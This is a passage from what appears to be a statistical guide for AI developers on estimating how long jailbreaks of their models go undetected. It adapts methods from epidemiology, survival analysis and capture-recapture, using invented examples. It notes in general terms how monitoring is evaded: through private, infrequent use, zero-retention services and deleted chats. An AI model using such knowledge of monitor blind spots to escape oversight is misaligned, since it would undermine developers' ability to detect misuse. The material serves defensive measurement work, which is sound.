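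In simulations of the Code Red worm, this roughly halved the mean squared error compared with treating the first observed probe as the time of infection. Because the errors are squared, the typical error fell by only about 30%. Most of the remaining error came from the wait before the first observed probe. That wait is random, and its actual length can't be determined from later probes, however many there are. The researchers used simulations because they knew of no public data on the true order of infections in a real worm outbreak.

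### When use is growing

If use grew as the jailbreak spread, the average gap between recorded uses mostly reflects the recent, busy period, so it's too short to add before the first recorded use.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose use doubles every three days for 20 days, and a search finds 11 of the uses at random. The earliest of the 11 will typically come eight or nine days after the true start, and the supposed 95% limit will reach back to the true start only about 22% of the time. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warned palaeontologists that if finds thin out towards the endpoint, the interval can look precise while being wrong far more often than it should.

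Strauss and Sadler used ammonites, extinct shellfish, from Seymour Island in Antarctica to test their assumption that finds are random and equally dense. If the assumption holds, the standard deviation of the gaps between finds should be close to their average, and the length of one gap should not help predict the length of the next. The ammonite data roughly passed both checks. A developer can run the same checks on a jailbreak, but with only ten gaps the checks will often miss a real trend.

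Palaeontologists have also developed corrections for uneven finds. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* uses a function for how likely each rock layer is to yield a fossil. A developer could correct for changes in total traffic this way, but usually doesn't know how a jailbreak's popularity grew. *Adaptive Credible Intervals On Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown* instead estimates the changing rate from the finds themselves, and in simulations its intervals were as reliable as stated, or nearly so. It is therefore a better choice for a small set of hits that seem to become more frequent.

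If there are many hits, the developer can fit a growth curve and follow it backwards:

days since use stood at one a day = doubling time × log₂(uses found per day ÷ recall)

If a search finds 64 uses a day and use doubles every three days, there was one use a day six doublings, or 18 days, earlier. If the search finds only a tenth of uses, the true figure is 640 a day and the estimate becomes 28 days. Missing 90% of the uses therefore moves the estimated date by only ten days here. An error in the doubling time can matter just as much. If it were four days instead of three, the two estimates would be 24 and 37 days.

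The first use comes before the rate reaches one use a day, though that rate is a convenient place to stop extrapolating backward. On a smooth curve with a three-day doubling time, there would already have been about four uses by then, and the total would have reached one about six days earlier.

The calculation also assumes that recall stays the same. Since recall is probably lowest for the oldest versions, use will seem to grow faster than it really did. For example, if recall doubled every 12 days until it reached 100%, use that appeared to double every three days would really have doubled every four, and the developer would estimate 18 days when the answer was 24.

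### Back-calculation from flagged conversations

A developer may have only the dates on which its monitor flagged conversations, because the accounts' earlier conversations have expired. Epidemiologists had a similar problem with AIDS in the 1980s. They could count AIDS diagnoses, but those patients had caught HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, years earlier. Without treatment, the stage with no symptoms typically lasts 8–11 years.

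The statisticians Brookmeyer and Gail worked backwards from the diagnoses, using what was known about the incubation period, the time from infection to AIDS. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, explain the method, which is called back-calculation. In its simplest form it relies on this relation:

expected cases in month i = the sum, over every month j up to i, of infections in month j × the share of infections that take i − j months to become cases

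This kind of sum, called a convolution, spreads each month's infections over the following months and adds up the results. Back-calculation works backward from the observed cases to estimate the monthly infections that would make those cases most probable. It also estimates how many people have been infected but not yet diagnosed.

The equivalents for a jailbreak are fairly natural:

| AIDS | Jailbreak |
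|---|---|
| Infection with HIV | Adoption: an account's first successful use |
| Incubation period | Time from adoption to the account's first flagged conversation |
| AIDS diagnosis | First flagged conversation |
| Infected but undiagnosed | Using the jailbreak but not yet flagged |

The inversion is unstable, as a small invented example shows. Suppose ten accounts adopt a jailbreak every week, and the monitor flags half of them that week and the other half a week later. The developer should see five flags in the first week and ten in each later week. By chance, it sees seven in the first week:

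| Week | Flags | True adoptions | Adoptions from exact inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Seven flags in the first week imply 14 adoptions, and the other seven accounts should be flagged in the second week. Only three of the second week's ten flags are then left for new adopters, which implies six adoptions, and the error keeps swinging back and forth. The error can also grow. If the monitor flagged a quarter of accounts in their first week and the rest a week later, four flags in the first week followed by ten in each later week would imply 16, −8 and 64 adoptions.

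Analysts prevent this by restricting the estimates. Hay, whose AIDS estimates were described by the US public health agency CDC, required the number of infections in each year to be at least zero. Others assume that the number of infections changes gradually or stays constant for years at a time. Sun and colleagues explain that the estimates can still swing with random changes in the data if these constant periods are too short or the curve is too flexible.

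Smoothing can make an estimated start date too early. A jailbreak can go from no users to 50 in a day, and a smooth curve will turn that jump into a gradual rise that begins before anybody had the jailbreak. Back-calculated dates can also be too late. *Identification of the first COVID-19 infections in the US* estimated the date of the first infection in each state, usually weeks before the first documented case. But its estimate was seven days after the first documented case in Arizona and four days after in Illinois. If a back-calculated start is later than a confirmed use, the developer should rely on the date of the confirmed use instead.

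### Where the delay distribution could come from

Back-calculation needs the whole distribution of delays between an account's adoption of the jailbreak and its first flag, including the share of accounts that the monitor never flags. The best source is probably accounts whose full history survives, because a reviewer can read back from the flag to the first success. But a 30-day log can't show a delay of 50 days, so a developer that measured only the delays it could see would underestimate them and put the start date too late.

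Earlier jailbreaks caught by the same monitor could help estimate the delay before detection, if people used them in a similar way. The developer could also have its own staff use a known jailbreak and measure how long the monitor takes to flag it. But staff may be easier to catch than a careful attacker who asks one question a month, and accounts that the monitor has never flagged provide no delay to measure.

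The delay distribution can also change. Antiretroviral treatment lengthened the time from HIV infection to AIDS, so epidemiologists had to let the incubation period depend on the date of infection. For a jailbreak, the delay is more likely to shorten suddenly, because a developer can retrain its monitor. The new monitor may flag dozens of long-time users in one day, and an analyst who still uses the old delays will wrongly infer a wave of adoption.

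A model can fit the data well even if its assumed delays are wrong. In *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell found that several incubation distributions matched the reported AIDS cases equally well but gave very different histories of infection. They concluded that backcalculation may be too unreliable to use without other evidence. Their 1993 review, *Backcalculation of HIV Infection Rates*, also called for complementary approaches.

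The delay is harder to estimate for jailbreaks than for infections, because epidemiologists could study groups of people whose infection dates they knew. If the monitor's first flags came on day 40, a typical delay of 5 days would put adoption around day 35, while a typical delay of 20 days would put it around day 20. Without good evidence about the delays, the developer should report both dates.

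If an account's history survives, reading it is better than estimating the start date. Back-calculation is most useful for accounts whose early conversations have expired, and for estimating how many users the monitor has yet to flag.

### How far jailbreaks resemble epidemics

When a jailbreak passes from person to person, chance affects its spread most while only a few people have it. Suppose one person starts with a jailbreak, each user uses it once a day, and each is equally likely to pass it on at any moment, at a rate that doubles the expected number of users every three days. If growth followed this doubling exactly, use would reach 64 a day after 18 days. With random spread, it takes about 20 days on average, and between 12 and 34 days in 95% of cases. About 60% of the variance in that time comes from the wait for the second user.

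*Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) handled this randomness by simulating epidemics. Each simulation began with one infected person, who infected a random number of others, and some of the infections were detected after a random delay. The researchers kept only the simulations whose daily case counts resembled the real ones, and continued until they had 5,000 of them. When they tested the method on simulated epidemics with known start dates, the median estimate was within two or three days of the true date.

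They then applied it to the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus in the UK. They estimated from 406 samples that the first infection happened about 30 days before the first known sample, with a 95% range of 10 to 60 days. The start was therefore uncertain by weeks, even with hundreds of cases of a well-studied disease. The researchers could take the rate of spread, the chance of detection and the delay from earlier studies, but a developer facing a new jailbreak would have to guess most of them.

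The method dates only outbreaks that took hold. If one person used a jailbreak in January and told nobody, and another person reinvented it in March and shared it, the method would estimate the date of the March outbreak. The detection lag, however, starts with the January use.

A long private phase causes the same problem when the original user later shares the jailbreak. If one person uses it once a month for six months and then posts it on a forum, a growth curve or a back-calculation will give a start date close to the time of the post, because the growth after the post contains no information about the earlier use. An early hit in the logs may be the only sign of the private phase, and an analyst could easily dismiss it as an outlier.

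In *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Rossman and Jarić estimated when outbreaks began from the first few reported cases, by reversing a method that conservation scientists use to date extinctions from the last few sightings. They excluded unusually early cases in several countries because they might not have led to the main outbreak. In Italy, this moved the estimated start from January 1 to February 20, 2020. Excluding them is defensible for dating an outbreak, but a developer should keep any isolated early use that it can confirm.

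Their 95% interval for France was too late. It began on January 4, 2020, but doctors reviewing old medical records found a patient who had come to hospital on December 27, 2019. Jijón and colleagues also criticised the study's case data as outdated, and found that newer data greatly changed the estimated date of the first infection.

Looking at each account separately helps find an early user who used the jailbreak infrequently. Suppose one account used it on days 40, 70 and 100, while another used it every day from day 35. The second account has the earliest recorded use, but subtracting each account's average gap from its first recorded use gives an estimated start of day 10 for the first account and day 34 for the second. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated worm whose first infected computer sent probes unusually slowly. Using the spacing between each computer's probes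 identified that computer about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for choosing the computer with the earliest probe.

Taking the earliest estimate from hundreds of accounts would exaggerate the detection lag, because some accounts will have early estimates by chance. It makes more sense to use the estimates to decide which accounts' histories to read.

Public posts can also make use jump instead of growing steadily. If a jailbreak goes from one use a day to 64 a day after a post, fitting a growth curve will give a doubling time of four hours and a start date of the previous day. A better model for the burst is a single release that reaches many people at once. *Estimating Time and Size of Bioterror Attack* (Walden and Kaplan, 2004) uses such a model to estimate when an attack happened and how many people it infected from the dates of the early cases, with a calculation simple enough for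 a spreadsheet. *Estimating the Location and Spatial Extent of a Covert Anthrax Release* (Legrand, Egan and colleagues, 2009) extends the approach to the place of release, and its method could date a release after a few cases in small simulated outbreaks. Applied to flagged conversations, this kind of model could date a post that nobody has found, but it would still miss any private use before the post.

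If one person opens a new account whenever the developer bans the old one, each account will count as a separate adoption. The spacing method also assumes that the uses are independent. If the 11 uses in the earlier example came from just three sittings, the developer effectively has three sightings, and the 95% limit rises from 7 days to about 69 if the span is still 20 days. Roberts and colleagues reduced this problem by counting days with at least one case instead of counting cases. A developer could likewise count days with at least one use, and group accounts that share a payment card or other identifying details.

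When use is automated, the number of requests doesn't indicate how long a jailbreak has been exploited. A script might send 24,000 successful requests on its first day. An analyst who assumed that use had been doubling every three days would conclude that there was one successful request a day about 44 days earlier, even though the person running the script might have found the jailbreak that morning. Before fitting a curve, the developer should separate automated traffic from the rest and count each run of a script once.

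## Estimating typical lags from incomplete dates

A developer that has detected several jailbreaks may want to know how long detection usually takes. It will know when some of them were first used, but for others it will know only that people were already using them when the logs began. If it averages only the lags it can measure, the result will be too short, because longer lags are more likely to have started before the logs did.

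Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can use both kinds of case. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applied it to jailbreaks, but counted how many attack strategies a tester tries before one works and did not measure detection lags.

### Survival, hazard and likelihood

The survival function S(t) is the share of jailbreaks still undetected t days after their first use. If S(30) = 0.3, 30% of lags are longer than 30 days.

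The hazard is the rate at which the developer detects jailbreaks that have escaped so far. With a hazard of 0.05 a day, it detects about one in 20 of the remaining jailbreaks each day. If the hazard never changes, the lags follow an exponential distribution:

S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean lag and 1/m is the hazard

A jailbreak's hazard may well change over time. It could rise as more people use the jailbreak and give the monitor more chances to catch it. Across a mixed group of jailbreaks, the average hazard could fall as the developer catches the easy ones and the hard ones remain.

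The likelihood is the probability of the observed lags under an assumed distribution. An analyst calculates it for different values of m and picks the value that makes the observations most probable. Each jailbreak contributes one factor, which depends on what the developer knows about its lag:

| What the developer knows | Invented example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The exact lag | First use was 8 days before detection | f(8), the probability density at 8 days |
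| A minimum (right-censored) | The jailbreak was in use when the 30-day logs begin | S(30) |
| A maximum (left-censored) | There are no logs, but the model is 4 days old | 1 − S(4) |
| A range (interval-censored) | The jailbreak was in use when the logs begin, and the model is 50 days old | S(30) − S(50) |

If a jailbreak was first used before the logs begin, the date of first use is left-censored, because it falls at some unknown point to the left of the logs on a timeline. The lag until detection is right-censored, since an earlier first use means a longer lag.

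Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, write that censoring can also occur when a researcher sees a condition without knowing when it began. Their example, which they call left-censored, measures the time from an operation, whose date is known, to the return of a cancer. If the cancer is back by the three-month check-up, it took less than three months to return. Their description also seems to fit a jailbreak that was already in use, but the developer knows when that lag ended and not when it started. The lag therefore has a minimum instead of a maximum. If an analyst entered a lag known only to be over 30 days as left-censored, the software would treat it as under 30 days.

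The maximum in the last two rows comes from the model's release date. *Estimation of delay to diagnosis and incidence in HIV* sets a similar limit by assuming that patients caught the virus no earlier than their 16th birthday or the start of 1980.

Using the factor S(30) − S(50) assumes that every possible start date is equally likely before the lag is taken into account. If attackers rush to test each new model, the first use was probably soon after the release, and the lag close to 50 days. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that this assumption becomes a poor approximation when the range of possible dates is long.

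### Ten invented jailbreaks

Suppose a developer with 30 days of logs has detected ten jailbreaks. Seven had lags of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 20 days, and the other three were already in use when the logs began.

| Estimate | Days |
|---|---|
| Mean of the seven known lags | 9.3 |
| Mean if the other three lasted exactly 30 days | 15.5 |
| Mean of the best-fitting exponential distribution | 22.1 |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 12 |

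The mean of 9.3 days is too low because it leaves out the three longest lags. Counting each of those as exactly 30 days still underestimates the mean lag, but it correctly gives the average number of a jailbreak's first 30 days that pass before detection.

For the exponential distribution, each known lag t contributes (1/m) × e^(−t/m) and each censored lag contributes e^(−30/m). The known lags add up to 65 days and the censored ones to at least 90, so the product is:

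likelihood = (1/m)⁷ × e^(−155/m)

The likelihood is largest when m = 155 ÷ 7, or 22.1 days. The three censored jailbreaks add 90 days to the 155 but are not counted in the 7. This mean is more than twice the naive one, which substantially changes estimates of exposure.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it to study how long known flaws remain in software projects. For jailbreaks, the formula is:

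S(t) = the product, over each known lag up to t, of (1 − jailbreaks with that lag ÷ jailbreaks with that lag or longer)

One of the ten jailbreaks had a lag of 2 days, so S falls to 0.9. One of the remaining nine had a lag of 3 days, so S falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. S reaches 0.5 at 12 days, which is the median lag, and stops at 0.3 after 20 days.

In this example, putting the ten lags in order and counting gives the same answer. The estimator is more useful when the limits differ. Suppose an eleventh jailbreak came from a service with only 10 days of logs and was already in use when they began. It counts as undetected at 2, 3, 5 and 8 days, then drops out of the calculation. S is now 0.53 at 12 days and 0.42 at 15, so the median rises to 15 days.

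*Original Sin of npm* (2026), another study of software flaws, notes that heavily censored cases distort the median less than the mean. For the ten jailbreaks, the median would be 12 days whether the three longest lags were 31 days or 300. The true mean could be almost anything above 15.5 days, and the estimate of 22.1 days depends on assuming a constant hazard.

The estimates are also imprecise. A 95% interval runs from about 11 to 52 days for the exponential mean, and from 3 to more than 30 days for the median.

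The lag recorded as 20 days may have been longer. The developer's logs show 10 days without a hit before the earliest use it found. If people used this jailbreak as rarely as the one in the earlier log-search example, the developer would need about 15 such days to be reasonably confident that it had found the first use. Recording the lag as "at least 20 days" raises the exponential mean to 155 ÷ 6, or 25.8 days, and leaves the median at 12 days.

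Wrong dates can distort an estimate more than the wrong estimator. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) measured the time between the recorded exploitation of software flaws and the first recorded fix. They found that 40% of their exploitation dates were affected by an error in one of their data collectors, which had stored the dates when exploit code was published as dates of exploitation. For flaws whose recorded fix came after exploitation, correcting the error cut the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6. An analyst makes a similar mistake by entering the date of a forum post as the date a jailbreak was first used.

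### When the lag is known only to a range

Release dates put upper limits on the lags in the three censored cases. If the models had been out for 40, 60 and 200 days at detection, the lags lie between 30 days and those limits, and the exponential mean for all ten jailbreaks falls from 22.1 days to 19.0.

Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing each range with its midpoint and taking an ordinary average, because this can bias the result. Here it would give a mean of 26 days, mostly because it would assign the third jailbreak a lag of 115 days based only on the model's age.

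The Turnbull estimator extends the Kaplan-Meier approach to ranges. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) describes the usual way to calculate it. The analyst divides the timeline at the ends of all the ranges, guesses how much probability belongs in each piece, and repeats two steps until the answer stops changing:

1. Share out each jailbreak among the pieces within its range, in proportion to the current guess.
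2. Add up the shares in each piece and divide by the number of jailbreaks to get a new guess.

For example, suppose six jailbreaks have lags in these ranges, and the analyst starts by guessing 60%, 20% and 20% for the first three weeks:

| Range of the lag | Jailbreaks | Share in week 1 | Share in week 2 | Share in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weeks 1–2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
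| Weeks 2–3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Dividing by six gives a new guess of 42%, 25% and 33%. Further rounds bring all three weeks to a third.

The method can also settle on a wrong answer. These six ranges come from an artificial example by the statisticians Gentleman and Geyer, which *Maximum Approximate Bernstein Likelihood Estimation in Proportional Hazard Model for Interval-Censored Data* (2019) reproduces. If the analyst's first guess gives week 2 zero probability, every later round leaves it at zero, and the procedure stops with probabilities of a half, zero and a half for the three weeks. The observed ranges are 1.4 times as probable if each week has a probability of one third as they are under that answer. Starting with some probability in every piece avoids this error.

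The Turnbull estimator puts probability only where it raises the likelihood. For the three jailbreaks with lags of 30–40, 30–60 and 30–200 days, it puts the entire 30% between 30 and 40 days, where all three ranges overlap, even though the second and third lags may have been longer than 40 days. The estimator also does not determine how the probability is spread within an interval, as *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) explains. With these data, the estimated share of lags over 30 days is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how those lags are distributed.

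According to *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021), the estimator's error can shrink as slowly as one over the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error would then take about eight times as many jailbreaks, compared with four times for most estimates.

### Jailbreaks that are missing from the data

Jailbreaks that the developer hasn't detected yet are missing from the data entirely, unlike those with censored lags, which the developer knows exist. Statisticians call this right truncation. It makes recent jailbreaks look as if the developer caught them quickly, because a jailbreak that people started using a week ago can be in the data only if its lag was under a week.

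Suppose 12 jailbreaks come into use every month. The developer detects four of them in the same month, four a month later and four two months later. At the end of March, it has these records:

| First used in | Detected the same month | Detected one month later | Detected two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| February | 4 | 4 | Not yet |
| March | 4 | Not yet | Not yet |

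Half of the 24 detected jailbreaks had a lag of zero months, although the true share is a third. Their average lag was 0.67 months, below the true average of one month.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a correction that applies the Kaplan-Meier method backwards, from the longest lag to the shortest. For each lag, the analyst uses only jailbreaks that started early enough for a lag of that length to show up:

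- A two-month lag can show up only for January's jailbreaks. It applies to 4 of those 12, or a third, so two thirds have a lag of one month or less.
- A one-month lag can show up for January's and February's. Of their 16 jailbreaks with a lag of one month or less, 8 took a month. Half of the two thirds therefore have a lag of zero months, which gives the correct answer of one third.

The correction can't show how many jailbreaks take longer to detect than the period the data covers. If another 100 jailbreaks came into use every month and each took a year to detect, the records at the end of March would be the same. The corrected shares therefore apply only to jailbreaks with lags of up to two months.

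An analyst can extend the estimate by assuming a distribution, but the result may depend mostly on that choice. Seaman and colleagues studied 304 people in England who had died with COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Their symptoms had started an average of 7.1 days before death. After correction, the estimated mean was between 19 and 36 days, even when the type of distribution stayed the same. Across two types of distribution, the estimated share of people who died more than 30 days after their symptoms started ranged from 21% to 88%. The two types gave much more similar curves over the range that the data covered.

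Dropping censored cases also creates truncation, as Charniga and colleagues point out. If the developer dropped the three longest lags in the ten-jailbreak example, it could still fit an exponential distribution truncated at 30 days. It would get a mean of 11.9 days and infer that about 8% of lags exceed 30 days, when three of the ten did. Keeping a case with a rough date makes more sense than deleting it and correcting for the deletion.

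A different bias arises if the developer groups jailbreaks by when it detected them and the number of new jailbreaks is growing. Recent starts then outnumber older ones, so short lags are too common among each month's detections. For example, if lags are exponential with a mean of 30 days and the number of new jailbreaks doubles every 30 days, the average lag among each month's detections will be about 18 days. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by start date instead and correcting for truncation. Correcting for both truncation and growth overstates the lag.

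In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) estimated how many incidents occurred each month, including those not yet reported, by dividing the number reported so far by the share they expected to have been reported. This turned an apparent recent decline into an increase. When they checked their predictions against the next year's data, the corrections made at the end of 2017 were too small for the most recent months, while most of those made at the end of 2018 were too large. The reporting delays had been changing, which is likely for jailbreaks too.

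Some ways of collecting cases instead find too many long lags. Suppose half of all jailbreaks last 2 days before detection and half last 60, and the developer audits its traffic on a random day. About 97% of the jailbreaks in use that day will be the 60-day ones, because most of the 2-day ones that started earlier will already have been detected. Guo (1993), in *Event-History Analysis for Left-Truncated Data*, explains that researchers can correct for this if they know when each case started. If they don't, the problem is practically intractable unless the hazard is constant or they discard the cases that were already under way.

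### Jailbreaks that end without detection

A jailbreak can stop working or fall out of use before the developer notices it. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- **Accidental repair.** An update meant for something else blocks the jailbreak. Newer models tend to resist jailbreaks better, as *JailMeter* (2026) also found, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an update can also weaken a defence, so an update may start one jailbreak while ending another.
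- **Retirement.** The developer withdraws the model.
- **Abandonment.** People move on to something else. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, different jailbreaks dominated the simulated samples at different times in 2023 as votes on the JailbreakChat website shifted.

These competing endings shorten the lags that the developer sees. Suppose detection alone would take an average of 60 days and the other endings alone would take an average of 30, both with constant hazards a = 1/60 and b = 1/30. Then:

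share of jailbreaks detected = a ÷ (a + b) = 1/3

average lag of the detected jailbreaks = 1 ÷ (a + b) = 20 days

The developer would see an average lag of 20 days and might conclude that its monitoring is three times as fast as it is. The 20-day average correctly describes the jailbreaks it caught, but 60 days is the better figure for judging the monitoring. If the developer updated its models less often, the average lag would move towards 60 days.

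To estimate the 60 days, the developer needs some record of the jailbreaks that ended without being detected. It could run new monitors on old logs and test the jailbreaks they find on both the old and new versions of the model. It could then treat a jailbreak that an update accidentally blocked as right-censored on the day of the update, because detection would have taken at least that long. This works if updates block jailbreaks regardless of how soon the developer would have detected them. Treating abandoned jailbreaks the same way is less convincing, since people may drop a jailbreak because they expect the developer to notice it soon.

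Abandonment also makes the detection lag longer than the period of actual use. If the last user stops using a jailbreak on day 20 and a bounty hunter reports it on day 60, the detection lag is 60 days, but people exploited the jailbreak for only 20. A developer should report both figures if it can.

### Differences between jailbreaks

A single typical lag can hide large differences between groups of jailbreaks. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, a monitor should catch an effective, widely used jailbreak soon after its first use, but a private one gives the monitor few chances to detect it.

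Suppose half of all jailbreaks are popular, with a mean lag of 5 days, and half are private, with a mean lag of 100 days. The overall mean is 52.5 days, which describes neither group. After 30 days, over 99% of the jailbreaks still undetected are private, and these will go undetected for another 100 days on average. A developer that relied on the overall mean would expect to find them much sooner than it will.

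Sangari and Dallal saw a similar split in cyber incidents. The distribution of delays had two peaks, which they interpreted as one group of incidents that organisations discover almost at once and another that takes much longer to discover and disclose. They estimated that 8–18% of incidents were in the fast group, depending on the period.

Severity may also matter. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that notification takes longer for larger data breaches than for smaller ones, and that the patterns shift over time. If severe jailbreaks also take longer to detect, an average dominated by minor ones will understate the lag for severe ones. The developer could estimate each group separately, but if only three of its ten jailbreaks are universal, it will learn very little about how long universal ones go undetected.

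Lags can also change as jailbreaks and monitors change. When it was not retrained, the *JailbreaksOverTime* detector went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% in nine months, so a developer's early lags may not predict its later ones well.

A harder problem arises if the length of a lag is related to whether the developer can date it. Clark and colleagues explain that standard methods require censoring to be uninformative, meaning that a censored case has the same prospects from then on as the cases still under observation. A fixed 30-day window for every jailbreak meets this requirement because the cut-off doesn't depend on anything the attacker does. But careful attackers may choose a service with zero retention or delete old chats, and they probably also go undetected for longer.

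The developer can test how much this matters by trying extreme assumptions. Suppose it detected five more jailbreaks on services with no logs, in addition to the original ten:

| Assumption about the five lags | Median of all 15 |
|---|---|
| All under 2 days | 5 days |
| Similar to the other ten | 12 days |
| All over 30 days | Over 30 days |

The middle row is reasonable if the five cases came from ordinary customers with strict privacy rules. If they came from attackers who chose those services to avoid leaving a record, the last row is more plausible, and leaving the five out would badly understate the typical lag.

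### Choosing a distribution from a small sample

Charniga and colleagues recommend fitting several distributions and comparing them. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, is a natural alternative to the exponential because it allows for a few very long lags. Fitting both to the ten invented jailbreaks gives:

| | Exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
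| Median | 15 days | 14 days |
| Mean | 22 days | 30 days |
| Lags over 90 days | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Lags over 180 days | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 48 |

The data from the ten jailbreaks don't show whether the exponential or the log-normal distribution is right. They are about 1.9 times as probable under the best-fitting log-normal as under the best-fitting exponential, but the log-normal has an extra adjustable parameter, which would usually improve the fit somewhat even if the exponential were correct. A standard penalty for the extra parameter puts the exponential slightly ahead.

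Formal tests are also unreliable with so few cases, because the usual tests for comparing such distributions behave poorly in small samples, as Belzile (2023) notes in *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes*. He suggests simulating many datasets from the simpler distribution, with the same censoring and truncation as the real data, and checking how often the more complex one appears to fit better by at least as much. In his example, the data clearly ruled out a constant risk of death at very old ages, but the sample was much larger, with 2,489 people in Japan who had died at 108 or older.

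A hundred jailbreaks in the same proportions would clearly favour the log-normal over the exponential. But the logs would still contain no exact lag over 30 days, so the shape of the distribution beyond that point would remain an assumption. A third distribution could match the log-normal up to 30 days and have a mean of 20 days or 200. The developer needs some cases with older evidence to learn how long the longest lags are, such as a preserved account history or a finder's dated record of an early success. Even two or three such cases could be more informative than dozens more jailbreaks with 30-day logs.

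## Estimating how many jailbreaks remain undetected

A developer can search for jailbreaks in two independent ways and use the overlap to estimate how many remain undetected. If both searches find mostly the same jailbreaks, few are probably left, but if there is almost no overlap, each search must be missing most of them. Dividing the estimated number of undetected jailbreaks by the rate of detection estimates the typical lag between first use and detection, without requiring the dates of first use.

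### From marked animals to jailbreaks

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. To count the fish in a pond, a biologist catches 40, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 30, and 10 of them have marks. Since a third of the second catch is marked, the 40 marked fish are probably about a third of the population, which makes about 120 fish.

For jailbreaks, suppose one search finds n₁, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the searches are independent, the first should have found the same share of the second search's jailbreaks (m ÷ n₂) as of all jailbreaks (n₁ ÷ N). Setting the two shares equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total, N:

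N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction fixes the second problem and reduces the first:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, a bounty finds 24 jailbreaks in 90 days and monitoring finds 18, 9 of which the bounty also found. The developer therefore knows of 24 + 18 − 9 = 33. The Lincoln-Petersen estimator gives a total of 48, and the Chapman estimator gives 25 × 19 ÷ 10 − 1 = 46.5, which leaves about 13.5 undetected. A 95% interval for the total runs from about 37 to 81, so between about 4 and 48 jailbreaks could remain undetected even if every assumption holds.

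Researchers introduced the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the team uses the overlap between their lists of defects to help decide whether to inspect it again.

### From a count to a lag

Suppose one jailbreak comes into use every three days and each goes undetected for 30 days. On a typical day, ten jailbreaks will be in use and undetected, because that is how many started in the past 30 days. In general, the undetected stock equals the number of new jailbreaks a day times the mean lag. In a steady state, the developer detects jailbreaks as fast as new ones appear, so:

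mean lag = undetected jailbreaks ÷ jailbreaks detected a day

In the example, the developer detected 33 jailbreaks in 90 days, or 0.37 a day. Dividing the estimated 13.5 unseen jailbreaks by that rate gives a mean lag of about 37 days. The interval of 4 to 48 jailbreaks becomes a range of 12 to 131 days.

If some jailbreaks end without detection and the hazards are constant, the formula gives the average time detection would take if nothing else ended a jailbreak first. In the earlier example of competing endings, this was 60 days instead of 20.

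The stock in this formula should include only jailbreaks that somebody is using. A bounty also finds jailbreaks that no customer has tried, and these have no detection lag. Suppose the developer searches its logs and finds that outsiders had used only 16 of the 24 bounty jailbreaks, including the 9 that monitoring also caught. Repeating the calculation with 16, 18 and 9 gives an estimate of 31.3 jailbreaks in use, of which the developer knows 25. That leaves 6.3 unseen and reduces the mean lag to about 23 days. But the log search will miss some rarely used jailbreaks, so this lag may be too low.

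A more basic problem with the calculation is that capture-recapture assumes a closed population, in which no jailbreaks appear or disappear during the 90 days, while the lag formula assumes a steady flow of new ones. If 13.5 jailbreaks were undetected at the start and the developer detected 33 over the period, at least 19 of those 33 must have started after the count began.

Jailbreaks that start during the search period make the estimate too low. One that starts on day 85 gives both searches only five days to find it, so both will probably miss it, and the overlap provides little information about such cases. Suppose jailbreaks arrive steadily, the true mean lag is 60 days, and detected jailbreaks stay unfixed so that the other search can still find them. With suitable detection rates, the bounty would find about 24 and monitoring 18 or 19, with 9 or 10 found by both. These counts nearly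 match the example's, but 22 jailbreaks would remain undetected rather than the estimated 13.5.

A shorter window would better fit the assumption of a closed population but leave too little overlap between the searches. If there were 48 jailbreaks throughout and each search worked at a constant rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would reduce the expected overlap from 9 jailbreaks to between 1 and 2.

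### Fixes that prevent rediscovery

A biologist puts the marked fish back, but a developer usually fixes a jailbreak soon after detecting it. The second search then can't find the fixed jailbreak, so the two searches overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

Suppose again that there are 48 jailbreaks throughout, but the developer fixes each one ten days after first detecting it. The bounty would find about 21 and monitoring 14, with only 2 found by both. The developer would still know of 33 jailbreaks, but Chapman's formula would give a total of 109. That implies a mean lag of about 207 days and 76 jailbreaks still undetected, when there are really only 15.

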